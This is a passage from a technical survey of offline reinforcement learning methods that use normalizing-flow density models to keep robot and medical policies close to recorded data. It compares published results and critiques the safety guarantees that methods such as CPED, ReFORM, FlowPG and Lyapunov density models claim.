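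Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model did well because its log densities were so low that u stayed near 1 almost everywhere, which made the policy cautious. A constant penalty doesn't distinguish familiar steps from unfamiliar ones, but it could still favour recorded steps over imagined ones, because the recorded steps in the mixture carry no penalty. On the medical data, the same type of model gave a penalty of about zero throughout, so where the threshold falls seems to matter at least as much as how well the model ranks its inputs.

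The coupling flow scored highest on the walker, but its 2-point lead over plain MOBILE has a standard error of about 2. The continuous flow's average of 49.2 shows that a density penalty can also seriously reduce performance. Tumay and colleagues link this result to a fluctuating penalty and the difficulty of predicting when the walker's episodes end.

With MBPO, the penalty clearly helped on Half Cheetah, where the coupling flow raised the score from 63.7 to 86.0. The diffusion model reached 85.7 despite being a much worse detector. On the other two robots, MBPO failed with or without the penalty. The coupling flow scored 10.0 on the hopper and 10.1 on the walker, compared with 4.8 and 3.2 for MBPO alone. These robots can fall, and if the dynamics model fails to predict a fall, the imagined episode continues to accumulate rewards.

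The ensemble penalty was therefore far more useful than the density penalty for the two robots that can fall. On the hopper, MOBILE without a density model scored 95.2, while MBPO with the flow scored 10.0, and both used five-step rollouts. The walker scores are harder to compare because MOBILE used one-step rollouts there. On D4RL's medium-quality datasets with nothing deleted, adding the flow to MOBILE changed the score by less than one point on Half Cheetah and the walker and lowered it by 4 points on the hopper.

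All these results depend on the weight L, which Tumay and colleagues chose by trying six values in the simulator, with one seed and 100 evaluation episodes. They gave the competing methods the same tuning budget, so the comparison is fair in that respect. They also argue that the usual ways of judging a policy from recorded data are least reliable in the sparse regions that matter here. But a hospital or the owner of a fragile robot can't try out six untested policies. The weights chosen for the coupling flow ranged from 0.2 on the medical data to 0.8 on several robot tasks, although scores varied little with L in a check with two seeds.

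### A simulated heart pump

In the medical task, the policy should lower the support level of a heart pump while the patient stays stable, a process called weaning. Tumay and colleagues tested each method with ten seeds and 1,000 simulated six-hour episodes. Unlike the robot experiments, this one measured more than the return:

- The reward measures the patient's condition from blood pressure, heart rate and the strength of the pulse.
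- The weaning score averages the policy's choices over stable periods. Lowering the pump by one or two levels earns that many points, and raising it costs one.
- The action change penalty adds up all changes of more than two levels, since abrupt changes can harm a patient.

No method was best on all three measures. The coupling flow gave the highest weaning score. Among the GORMPO policies, the continuous flow gave the highest reward and the lowest action change penalty. Both flows earned more reward than MBPO, MOBILE and CORMPO, an earlier method that combines a kernel density penalty with rewards designed for this task. CORMPO had the lowest action change penalty of all the methods, but a low weaning score. GMB-TRPO, a competing method for medical treatment, earned more reward than the continuous flow, but it changed the level much more often and did little weaning. The autoencoder and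 the diffusion model hardly penalised anything, and their policies left patients less stable.

The simulator, which Tumay and colleagues call a digital twin, is itself a learned model. The records rarely show unstable patients on low pump support, so the twin has little data on the cases where a weaning policy could do harm. The stability test also uses only the rates of change of three measurements. A patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low but steady would pass, and lowering pump support would then earn points, though the separate reward would reflect the low pressure. Tumay and colleagues state that the simulation limits what they can conclude about clinical safety. The pump's manufacturer, Abiomed, helped fund the study and employs one of the researchers.

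### Restricting a policy's actions

A method without a dynamics model can use the density to constrain the policy directly. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced CPED, which maximises the estimated value Q(s, a) of the policy's actions while keeping their density under the behaviour policy above a threshold.

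CPED turns the condition into a penalty with a weight α, known as a Lagrange multiplier. An action one nat less likely under the behaviour density must then have an estimated value at least α higher to be worth choosing. The weight starts high, while the value estimates are still poor, and falls in steps, so the restriction is weakest at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues found that this schedule gave better returns than a constant weight on most of their simulated robot tasks.

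Zhang and colleagues train the flow that provides the density with two objectives at once, maximum likelihood and an objective from generative adversarial networks. For the adversarial objective, a second network learns to distinguish the flow's samples from recorded data, and the flow learns to produce samples that the second network mistakes for recorded data. They added this objective because maximum likelihood tends to spread density over every group of data, however small, and can go wrong when the model does not match the data well.

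The threshold is the mean over the current training batch, so it can discourage many recorded actions as well as the unrecorded ones it is meant to exclude. For example, if six torques follow independent Gaussian distributions and the threshold is their mean log density, 42 per cent of the recorded actions fall below it. Zhang and colleagues chose the mean because a suitable percentile is hard to find in high dimensions and because averaging reduces the effect of errors in the density estimate.

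CPED averaged 88.0 on nine D4RL datasets of simulated running and walking, over five seeds. SPOT, an earlier method that restricts actions with an autoencoder's lower bound on the density, averaged 85.9. Three quarters of this lead came from one hopper dataset. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, CPED averaged 62.8 and SPOT 59.9, but implicit Q-learning, which uses no density model, averaged 65.4. CPED and SPOT also differ in how they train the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the flow.

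Zhang and colleagues also prove that CPED converges to the best value function within the data, with probability approaching one. The proof that the density estimate is accurate relies on smooth function classes instead of the neural networks that the method uses.

### A penalty in the value function

The Flow Actor-Critic of Chae and colleagues places the density in the critic, the network that estimates Q(s, a). After fitting a continuous flow to the behaviour density, the method gives each action that the policy proposes a weight

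w = max(0, 1 − p(a | s)/ε),

where ε is a threshold on the density itself, not on its logarithm. Training then pushes down the estimated value of the policy's actions in proportion to w. An action at half the threshold density gets a weight of 0.5, and one three nats below the threshold gets 0.95. Like GORMPO's penalty, the weight is nearly constant from there on.

A separate term penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the action that the behaviour flow generates from the same random latent point. Chae and colleagues argue that this penalty is not enough alone when good actions are rare in the data. A strong penalty makes the policy copy the mediocre actions that make up most of the data, while a weak one lets it choose actions that the critic overrates. If the critic undervalues actions outside the data, the penalty can be weak without that risk.

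They prove what the critic converges to when it stores a separate value for every state and action. Where the estimated density is above ε, the usual update stays unchanged. Below ε, each update lowers the value by

(α/2) · w · π(a | s)/β(a | s),

where π is the policy, β the true behaviour density and α the strength of the penalty. If w is 0.5 and the policy favours an action 20 times as strongly as the data do, the reduction is 5α. For actions that never occur in the data, the value falls without limit.

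The proof makes an exception for actions that never occur but have an estimated density above ε. This case arises on a bridge of false density between two groups of actions, and training a policy to seek high values can lead it there, although Chae and colleagues consider the case highly unlikely.

A threshold ε that is too low can also disable the penalty. Chae and colleagues propose two ways to set it. The first uses the lowest density of any recorded state-action pair, so that no recorded action counts as unfamiliar. A single extreme outlier would then bring ε close to zero, and the penalty would almost never apply. The second takes ε from the current training batch, and they recommend it for datasets that cover few states but contain varied actions.

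They report the best results up to that time on datasets from D4RL and the newer benchmark OGBench. They also found that when the data had several groups of actions, a related penalty performed worse with a Gaussian than with the flow.

### The likelihood of recorded actions

Three other methods from 2026 use a flow as the policy and compute the log density of recorded actions under it. CPED does the reverse, computing the density of the policy's actions under a model of the data. Suppose a policy copies the data 90 per cent of the time but otherwise chooses actions 20 nats less likely than usual under the behaviour density. The average log density of the policy's actions under the behaviour density then falls by 2 nats, while that of the recorded actions under the policy falls by −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats. A likelihood term on recorded actions therefore encourages the policy to keep assigning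 them probability but does little to stop it from choosing new ones.

Tarasov and Katzschmann combine such a term with two others in ReBRAC-v2. Their policy maximises the estimated value and the log density of recorded actions, while the other two terms penalise the squared and absolute distances between its own actions and the recorded ones. The distance terms directly discourage actions far from the recorded ones, but the squared distance can favour an action that was never recorded. If half the recorded actions are at 0 and half at 1, a policy that chooses 0 and 1 equally often has an average squared distance of 0.5, while one that always chooses 0.5 has an average of 0.25. The likelihood term counteracts this by requiring some density at 0 and 1.

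Tarasov and Katzschmann ran ablations that removed or replaced one part at a time, and the full combination kept the highest average score even after they retuned the alternatives. They also dropped a critic penalty from an earlier version of the method because it had made little difference. That penalty measured distance from recorded actions, so dropping it is not evidence against the density-based penalty of Chae and colleagues. ReBRAC-v2 chooses among its candidate actions without checking their density. Before choosing, it adjusts them in two steps of at most 0.01 each, which can't move an action far from what the flow proposed.

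In *SERNF*, Yang, Tarasov and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real robot hands. Their flow generates ten actions at a time, and training maximises the estimated value of the generated sequence plus λ times the log density of the demonstrated sequences. They varied λ from 0.01 to 1 on three simulated tasks with four seeds. Very small values made learning unstable, and large ones kept the policy too close to the demonstrations. They chose 0.1 and also used it on the real robots.

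In one real task, the robot had to take scissors from a case and cut a hanging piece of tape. It succeeded in 4 of 25 trials after imitation learning, 6 after offline training with the likelihood term, and 21 after a further 60 practice attempts on the robot, so most of the improvement came from new experience. Yang and colleagues also tried a different type of policy with a squared-distance term, and that policy never succeeded after offline training. This is only weak evidence in favour of likelihood, because they could not find a stable weight for the squared-distance term and the policies differed in other ways too.

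RoMAN-Flow, by Wang and colleagues, relies most heavily on recorded actions. Its policy update uses only the weighted likelihood of recorded sequences, so the critic never has to evaluate sequences generated by the policy, which avoids the main source of overrated actions. Rare sequences are not disadvantaged if they worked well. However, the method does not explicitly penalise density that the flow spreads between the recorded sequences.

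Wang and colleagues compared RoMAN-Flow with the method of Yang and colleagues on the same three simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent over four seeds.

| Method and stage | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERNF, imitation | 79 | 96 | 61 |
| SERNF, offline reinforcement learning | 91 | 96 | 68 |
| RoMAN-Flow, imitation | 100 | 97 | 80 |
| RoMAN-Flow, offline reinforcement learning | 100 | 96 | 85 |

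RoMAN-Flow finished ahead on two tasks, but it already had most of its lead after imitation learning. Across the three tasks, reinforcement learning changed SERNF's results by 12, 0 and 7 points and RoMAN-Flow's by 0, −1 and 5, though RoMAN-Flow had no room to improve on Lift. The main ablation by Wang and colleagues varies only the size of the flow. Three versions with 34 to 466 million parameters succeeded on Square in 77 or 78 per cent of trials, and one with 686 million succeeded in 85 per cent. These results do not show how much the weighted likelihood contributed.

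Reinforcement learning raised RoMAN-Flow's average success rate over four tasks from 57.3 to 81.5 per cent on a real robot arm and hand, with objects placed outside the area the demonstrations covered. The robot could therefore handle some unfamiliar states, although RoMAN-Flow's likelihood term measures only how usual an action is in a given state.

### Return as a measure of safety

The five methods that restrict actions use the likelihood in different places, but their experiments measure similar outcomes.

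| Method | Action whose density counts | Where the density enters | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPED, Zhang and colleagues | the policy's, under the data model | policy | benchmark return |
| Flow Actor-Critic, Chae and colleagues | the policy's, under the data model | critic | benchmark scores |
| ReBRAC-v2, Tarasov and Katzschmann | the recorded one, under the policy | policy | benchmark scores |
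| SERNF, Yang and colleagues | the demonstrated one, under the policy | policy | success rate, speed |
| RoMAN-Flow, Wang and colleagues | the recorded one, under the policy | policy | success rate, computing time |

Returns and success rates partly reflect safety, because a walker that falls stops earning reward and a hand that drops the scissors fails the task. But a policy that never falls can have the same return as one that falls in every episode. Ignoring the small torque penalty, a walker that moves at 2 metres per second for all 1,000 steps collects 3,000 points, as does one that runs at 4 metres per second and falls after 600 steps.

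Success rates on real robots have a similar limitation. Yang and colleagues ended an episode if the robot reached an unsafe configuration, but they report only the share of successes, not how many episodes ended this way. In another task, picking up a rubber duck and putting it in a bowl, offline training cut the time of successful attempts from 8.9 to 7.1 seconds, but the success rate fell from 12 to 11 of 16 trials. They describe the new grasps as faster but less precise. Their reward was for completing the task, so it didn't penalise a rough grasp that worked. They name safety during practice on the robot as an open problem. The likelihood term doesn't address it directly, because during practice it applies only to the earlier recordings, not the new attempts.

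## Choosing actions through the flow's latent space

A latent-space policy picks a latent point z, and a flow conditioned on the state turns z into an action. A likelihood penalty, by contrast, lets the policy choose any action and discourages unusual ones. If every latent point within the policy's reach maps to an action typical of the data, training needs no penalty. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (Im, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural way to stay within the data, whereas penalties usually need sensitive tuning.

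### From latent point to action

Training has two stages. The first fits a flow to the recorded actions in each state by maximum likelihood and then freezes it. The second trains a policy network, which maps the state to z, to raise the estimated value Q(s, a) of the action that the flow produces from z. The gradient passes back through the flow to the policy network. For the walker, z has six coordinates, one for each torque.

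With a Gaussian base, this arrangement doesn't restrict the policy. The flow is invertible, so every action it can represent has a latent point, and a policy that can output any z can choose any of those actions. In the earlier example with one state and one action coordinate, the flow produces the action (z + 1)/2 in state s = 1. The latent point z = 10 then gives the action 5.5, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. If the value function overrates large actions, training will push the policy towards them.

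Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Let Offline RL Flow*, demonstrated the problem on points forming two interleaved half-moons. A flow with a Gaussian base reproduced the half-moons well, but the more they scaled up its latent samples, the more of the resulting points landed outside the data. They had seen latent policies drift outwards in the same way while maximising estimated value.

An older remedy is to clip each latent coordinate. PLAS, a 2020 method that uses a variational autoencoder, set the limit at 2. Akimov and colleagues tried several limits with a Gaussian flow on three walker datasets, collected from a half-trained policy (medium), that policy's training history (medium-replay), and half-trained and expert policies together (medium-expert). The best limit was different for each dataset. The middle column below gives the share of recorded actions that remain reachable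 after clipping if the flow fits perfectly.

| Limit on each coordinate | Recorded actions within reach | Dataset where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | medium-expert |
| 2 | 76% | medium-replay |
| 3 | 98% | medium |

A tight limit discards most of the data, and a loose one allows more extrapolation. Finding the right value requires testing several policies on the robot, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

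### A bounded base

Akimov and colleagues instead used a uniform base distribution over a box in which each latent coordinate lies between −1 and 1. To keep latent points inside the box, they added a hyperbolic tangent as the flow's last layer on the way to latent space. Because the base is uniform, a group of actions with 1 per cent of the model's probability takes up 1 per cent of the box. If the flow fits the data well, the box that the policy explores has no large regions without data.

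This method averaged 81.9 over three seeds on nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, and had the highest mean on seven of them. Implicit Q-learning averaged 77.3. PLAS averaged 57.8, mostly because it scored only about 3 on two datasets. On Half Cheetah, replacing the uniform base with an unclipped Gaussian made the policies much worse, but the two kinds of flow had almost identical validation losses, so validation likelihood does not reveal this problem. The experiments did not measure how often the policies took unusual actions or fell.

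In exact arithmetic, however, the box does not exclude any actions. The policy computes an unbounded number u and outputs z = tanh(u). The flow's first step back towards an action is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which restores u, so the policy can again choose any point in an unbounded space. The strange actions now correspond to values of z in thin layers along the walls of the box. Only a numerical safeguard can limit u, such as clipping z slightly inside the walls to avoid infinite values. If the clip is one millionth from the wall, u can still reach 7.25, eight standard deviations from the centre. The uniform base clearly helped in the experiments, but not because it makes strange actions impossible.

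In *ReFORM*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) use a bound that does hold. Their behaviour flow is a continuous flow with a uniform base distribution over a closed ball and no inverse hyperbolic tangent, so it maps the ball to a bounded set of actions. A second flow chooses latent points in the ball. If a solver step would leave the ball, the program removes the step's outward component to keep the point inside. They prove that the resulting policy can produce only actions that the behaviour flow could also produce. In practice, they replace the behaviour flow with a faster network that imitates it in one step, so the theorem applies only approximately.

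ReFORM used the same settings for all 40 of its OGBench tasks and scored best overall, even against methods with hand-tuned settings. With an unbounded Gaussian base, it produced severely out-of-distribution actions and learned nothing. Zhang, So and colleagues also restricted a Gaussian base to a ball that holds between 10 and 90 per cent of its probability. The results depended heavily on the percentage and never matched those of the uniform base.

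### What the bound does not cover

A bounded latent space limits the actions the policy can choose in each state, but it doesn't detect states unlike those in the training data. As with any flow conditioned on the state, the system still needs a separate check that flags states with low density p(s).

The box can also contain false density. In the earlier example with equal groups of actions near 0 and near 1, suppose the flow puts 1 per cent of its probability on the bridge between them. The bridge then occupies the latent points from −0.01 to 0.01. A policy that outputs z = 0 always takes an action near 0.5, which does not appear in the data. Every point in the box has the same base density, so nothing discourages the policy from doing this.

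ReFORM's theorem allows such actions too. A ball is connected, and a continuous map sends it to a connected set, so a behaviour flow that covers two separate groups of actions must also produce some actions in between. Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that their policy inherits any out-of-distribution actions of the behaviour flow. Computing log p(a | s) for the chosen action would catch many of them. In the example, the density on the bridge is about 0.01, a log density of −4.6, while the narrow groups on either side have far higher densities. A coupling flow can provide the log density with almost no extra computation, since it already computes the log scales when it produces the action.

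### Flows trained on permitted actions

A behaviour flow that fits its data perfectly still reproduces the harmful actions in that data. If engineers can specify which actions are permitted in each state, they can train a flow to produce those instead. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) does this for agents trained in a simulator. Its rule for the walker limits mechanical power to at most 10, calculated by multiplying each hinge's torque by its angular velocity and adding up the positive products.

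FlowPG's training target is a uniform distribution over the permitted actions. For most tasks, the researchers drew samples from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle bouncing around inside the permitted region, and then trained a coupling flow on the samples by maximum likelihood. When they first tried a Gaussian base, the permitted actions gathered near the origin of the latent space, points further out often mapped to forbidden actions, and the policy chose those points. They switched to a uniform base from −1 to 1, blurred slightly to make it differentiable. Because this flow has no inverse hyperbolic tangent to undo the policy's limits, the policy stays within that range.

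The flow does not guarantee that every point in the latent box maps to a permitted action. From random latent points, it produced a permitted action 99.98 per cent of the time for a simple two-jointed arm, but only 86.6 per cent for the walker. A projection step therefore replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one before the robot moves. The flow also left about 16 per cent of the walker's permitted actions out of the policy's reach.

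Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for samples. Let V(a, s) be the amount by which an action breaks the rules, which is zero for permitted actions. The target density is proportional to exp(−1000 V), so it is flat over the permitted region and drops steeply outside. Training draws latent points from a Gaussian, maps them to actions and minimises the average of

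1000 · V(a, s) − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian of the map from latent point to action. The first term pulls forbidden actions back inside, and the second spreads the actions out so that they fill the region.

This objective is a KL divergence from the model to the target, the reverse of the one minimised by maximum likelihood. It penalises probability outside the permitted region much more heavily. If 1 per cent of the flow's actions break a rule by 0.1 on average, the loss rises by 1 nat, whereas putting 1 per cent of the probability outside the data raises the maximum-likelihood loss by only about 0.01 nats. The reverse objective penalises gaps in coverage less. Covering only half of the permitted region raises the loss by just 0.7 nats, though the best action may be in the other half.

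This method has no strict guarantee either. It clips latent coordinates at ±3 and keeps the projection step. The table gives the percentage of all training steps, over ten seeds, in which the policy's action violated the constraints before projection. Neural Frank–Wolfe, the first method in the table, uses repeated optimisation rather than a flow to find permitted actions.

| Task | Neural Frank–Wolfe | FlowPG | Violation-trained flow |
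|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, convex rule | 22.71 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| Two-jointed arm, non-convex rule | 95.50 | 24.79 | 0.01 |
| Walker, first set of rules | 4.50 | 16.40 | 2.41 |
| Walker, second set of rules | 3.00 | 47.80 | 1.55 |
| Half Cheetah | 9.73 | 61.10 | 5.04 |

The violation rate at random latent points is a poor predictor of these figures, because a policy favours points that earn reward, and the flow may be wrong at some of them. Projection corrects all of these violations because the rules are exact formulas.

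Rules about the next state are harder to enforce. For these, Brahmanage and colleagues learned a linear approximation of how each action changes the safety cost. They used data from an agent that acted at random, which would be dangerous to collect on a real robot. In two tasks where a spaceship must avoid walls, 12.1 and 10.8 per cent of episodes still ended in a violation after projection, compared with 59.1 and 29.3 per cent for FlowPG.

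Engineers can also write the map by hand. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) constructs one invertible function per rule, each of which maps the whole action space into a permitted box, ball or ellipsoid. The flow is not trained, so it needs no training target. The functions run in order from the least to the most important rule, so a correct final function guarantees that the action obeys the most important one.

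The guarantee for earlier rules is weaker than the paper suggests. Suppose the first function maps an action to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second applies a hyperbolic tangent to keep it between −1 and 1. The two rules are compatible, but the second function moves 0.6 to 0.54, which breaks the first rule. Rietz and colleagues tested the method on a point that had to avoid obstacles and keep its battery above 20 per cent. They report almost perfect compliance throughout training across three seeds, and the agent learned as fast as one without rules. They call the test, which had only two action coordinates, a proof of concept.

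Sometimes engineers can test whether an action is permitted but have no formula for the rule. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) trains a flow policy with a safeguard that needs only this yes-or-no answer for each action. According to the paper, the method's simple flow paths may become unreliable when the permitted region has a very irregular shape.

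### Safe and unsafe demonstrations

For many household tasks, nobody can write down the safety rules, but people can label recordings as safe or unsafe. A flow trained only on the safe recordings can still assign high likelihood to unsafe actions. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in a grasping task with PARROT, an earlier latent-space method that learns only from successful demonstrations. PARROT gave high likelihood to many unsafe state-action pairs. Its training data contained no unsafe actions, so maximum likelihood did little to keep their density low.

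SAFER trains a conditional coupling flow on both kinds of recording. Leaving aside a regularising term, it maximises

log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c),

where λ sets the weight of the unsafe examples. The safety variable c summarises a window of recent states. A Transformer infers it, and it can hold information that the current camera image lacks, such as where a person was standing a moment ago. On a new task, a policy learns to choose latent points using only a signal for success, with no safety labels.

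On recordings from the untrained walker, SAFER's second term would lower the high density that an ordinary flow gives to falls. But the term has no upper limit, so training can keep improving the objective by driving the density of known unsafe actions towards zero, without learning anything more about safe ones. Unsafe actions are also unlikely but still reachable, because the flow's Gaussian latent space is unbounded, so the policy needs a limit on z too.

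Slack and colleagues tested SAFER on simulated grasping tasks inspired by the game Operation, in which players remove small objects without touching the sides. SAFER succeeded more often than earlier latent-space methods and had fewer safety violations. The method needs enough unsafe examples of the relevant kind, and for serious accidents these will usually have to come from simulation.

### Limiting the shift in latent space

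A policy can also stay close to the behaviour flow without a hard boundary. Zhuang, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL*, limit the divergence between the latent policy and the flow's base distribution. They use this limit to bound how far the action distribution can move, in both total variation distance and Wasserstein distance. An invertible map affects these two distances differently.

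Total variation, the largest gap between two distributions in the probability of any event, is the same in both spaces. For example, in a given state, the flow maps the event that the knee torque exceeds 0.9 to exactly one set of latent points, and each distribution gives that set the same probability as the event. The same holds for every other event. The KL divergence is also unchanged, because it depends only on density ratios, which the flow preserves.

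Suppose the base is a standard Gaussian and the latent policy is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by 0.5. The KL divergence between them is 0.125 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.25 here. The exact distance is 0.20. So for any flow, the latent policy makes no event in this state more than 20 percentage points more likely than it is under the behaviour flow.

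Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the map from latent points to actions never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, the Wasserstein distance between the action distributions is at most L times that between the latent distributions. In the example with one action coordinate, the slope from latent point to action is 1/2 at s = 1 and 1/20 at s = −1. The same latent shift of 0.5 moves the actions by 0.25 in the first state and by 0.025 in the second, although the total variation is 0.20 in both.

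L can be very large where the data form separate groups. In the earlier example with a log density of −20 nats between two groups, the slope of the map from latent point to action is about 200 million in the gap, so a bound with that factor is useless. L is also harder to compute than a coupling layer's determinant, because it depends on the block M of network derivatives as well as on the scales.

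Neither bound rules out actions unlike those in the data. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that any Wasserstein bound above zero permits some actions outside the data, unless the data already cover every action. For example, moving one action in 10,000 by a full unit of torque adds only 0.0001 to the average distance. A finite KL divergence keeps a policy within the support of the behaviour flow, but with a Gaussian base that support includes every action the flow can represent. Both bounds also measure the policy against the fitted flow, so errors in the flow affect them.

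### Reachability signals and measured violations

Zhuang and colleagues therefore also shape the flow itself, using signals from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which identifies the states from which a controller can keep to the rules indefinitely. A walker toppling forward may still be above the 0.8-metre limit, but its state is infeasible if no torque can keep it there. Their flow gives more weight to feasible behaviour, and a second network then searches for better actions near the centre of the flow's latent space. *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reweights the recorded behaviour by a learned feasibility value before fitting a flow. This value takes later steps into account, which a limit on the current action alone can't do.

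Zhuang and colleagues report consistently low violation rates with competitive returns on several benchmarks. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report detailed figures from their own comparison on eight simulated robot tasks and nine driving tasks. They measure safety cost, which accumulates through events such as collisions, speeding or leaving the road, and divide it by the permitted amount, so 1 is the limit. LSPC is another latent-space method, built on a variational autoencoder.

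| Method | Robots, return | Robots, cost | Driving, return | Driving, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Geometric control | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Wang and Zhang | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Geometric control stayed within the cost limit on all 17 tasks, with a highest cost of 0.54, while LSPC exceeded it on eight. These figures are average costs over three seeds with 20 episodes each, divided by the limit of 10 units per episode, not the share of episodes with a violation. A cost of 0.07 therefore means an average of 0.7 units per episode, which could come from many slight violations or a few bad episodes.

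Wang and Zhang's own method uses a Gaussian policy instead of a flow. The policy imitates the best low-cost recordings, and a learned classifier checks each action before the robot takes it. If an action fails the check, the system uses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost instead. This simpler design had lower average costs and higher average returns than geometric control, so keeping violations low in these benchmarks doesn't require a flow's latent space.

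## Keeping a whole trajectory where data are dense

A density limit, like the walker's height limit, can trigger too late, because a state-action pair that is common in the recordings may still lead to rare pairs whatever the agent does next.

### Where a check at each step fails

Let E(s, a) = −log p(s, a) be the anomaly score defined earlier. Suppose the walker can take a long stride or a short one, and the limit on E is 3. The long stride has E = 1 now and E = 2 at the next step, but after that E is at least 5 whatever torques are applied. The short stride has E = 2 at every step. Checking E one step at a time allows either stride, so a policy optimised for speed takes the long one and two steps later has no action within the limit.

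In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, Kang (2022) calls such states "irrecoverable". Her example is a drone that flies straight towards a tree because its next step is free of obstacles, and then can't turn in time.

Planning ahead keeps an agent away from low-density state-action pairs only within the planning horizon. For any horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a trap that works even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density exactly. For a horizon of ten steps, an agent starts at 0 on a number line, each action adds to its position, and the reward equals the action. The recordings contain one route left to −10, where the agent stays, and one right to 10, where the agent took one of, say, 100 different actions. Every pair along the two routes has probability 1/22, but each pair at position 10 has only 1/2,200. All ten pairs on the way right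 are common and earn more reward, so the planner chooses that route. After the first step right, the recordings contain no way back. A horizon of eleven steps would reveal this trap, but not one with routes a step longer.

Staying in the data has a price here, since the agent must go left and lose one point per step for ten steps.

### The Lyapunov density model

In control theory, a control Lyapunov function gives each state an energy that some action can always keep from rising. A system that starts at low energy can therefore stay there. Kang and colleagues apply the idea to densities. Let f(s, a) be the next state. A continuous function G(s, a) is a Lyapunov density model if it meets two conditions:

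1. For every pair (s, a), some next action a′ gives G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every pair, G(s, a) ≥ E(s, a).

Suppose the first pair has G ≤ −log c. By the first condition, the agent can choose its next action so that the next pair also has G ≤ −log c, and it can do so again at every later step. The set of pairs with G ≤ −log c is therefore control-invariant, meaning that an agent inside it can stay inside for ever. By the second condition, each pair the agent visits there has a density of at least c.

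A very large constant would also meet both conditions if E is bounded, but any useful limit on it would forbid everything. The least restrictive choice is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of E(sₜ, aₜ).

This value is the rarity of the rarest state-action pair that the agent will have to pass through if it makes the best choices from then on. It is 5 for the long stride and 2 for the short one, so a limit of 3 now allows only the short stride.

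Nobody can search over endless action sequences directly. Instead, the program starts with G = E and repeatedly applies the backup

G(s, a) ← max(E(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)).

Each application looks one step further ahead:

| Backups applied | Long stride | Short stride |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |

The procedure resembles Q-learning with a maximum in place of the sum of rewards, so a thousand ordinary steps can't outweigh one very strange one, as they could in a sum.

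How much the look-ahead rules out depends on the behaviour policy. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards without control. When the recorded actions are random and mostly small, the densest region contains many states where small actions can't stop the outward spiral, so the invariant set shrinks to a small area around the centre. When the data come from a noisy controller that stabilises the system, most of the dense region remains in the invariant set.

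### Learning the look-ahead from recordings

The real dynamics f are unknown, so Kang and colleagues learn G from recorded transitions:

1. Fit a spline coupling flow to the state-action pairs and compute E for each.
2. Train a network G to match max(E(s, a), γG(s′, π(s′))), where s′ is the recorded next state.
3. Train a policy π to choose actions with low G. It stands in for the minimum over a′.
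4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3.

Taking the minimum tends to select actions whose G is underestimated, just as taking the maximum in Q-learning tends to select overestimated ones. To counter this, an extra term from conservative Q-learning, an offline method, pushes G up on sampled actions.

In this procedure the flow scores only recorded pairs. For an action that nobody took, G depends on how its network extrapolates and on the extra term, but not on the low density the flow assigns there. The proofs instead use the larger of G and E, which takes the flow's density into account. This requires one more network pass per action and seems worth doing in practice.

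Discounting can make the choice of action depend on the units of measurement. With γ = 1, converting the walker's angles from radians to degrees adds 57 nats to every E and every G, and raising the limit by 57 leaves the decisions unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the long stride's values in degrees of 58, 59 and 62 become 58, 53 and 50, while the short stride starts at 59, so the look-ahead selects the long stride. Kang and colleagues used γ = 1 for their two simulated machines and 0.9 for a medical task.

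### What the guarantee requires

The invariance guarantee assumes that dynamics are deterministic, so each action has exactly one outcome. If a stride leads to pairs with E = 2 nine times in ten and E = 20 otherwise, step 2 above learns the average, 3.8. A limit of 4 would allow the stride, even though one time in ten the walker would end up far outside the data.

The guarantee also assumes an exact G. Kang and colleagues bound the damage from errors. Suppose the flow's log density is off by at most e_d nats at every pair, the average regression error in step 2 is ε, and looking more than K steps ahead changes nothing. Without discounting, the agent can then keep

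log p(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ log c − R·K·ε·exp(e_d)/c − e_d.

Here R is the largest factor by which density can rise along any trajectory. The density error lowers the floor directly, and also multiplies the regression error by a factor that grows exponentially with the density error. With log c = −3 and R·K·ε = 0.01, a density error of 1 nat lowers the floor from −3 to −4.5, and an error of 3 nats lowers it to −10.

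For a walker, R alone makes the bound useless. If the recordings contain a stumble 20 nats rarer than the stride the walker recovers to, R is at least 485 million, and ε must be below 10⁻¹⁰ to keep R·K·ε at 0.01. Discounting makes this worse by multiplying log c by γ^(−t). With γ = 0.99, a floor of −3 falls to −8 after 100 steps and to about −69,000 after a full episode of 1,000. The formula also applies only to discrete probabilities. For continuous densities, the paper bounds only the volume of the region where G is badly wrong.

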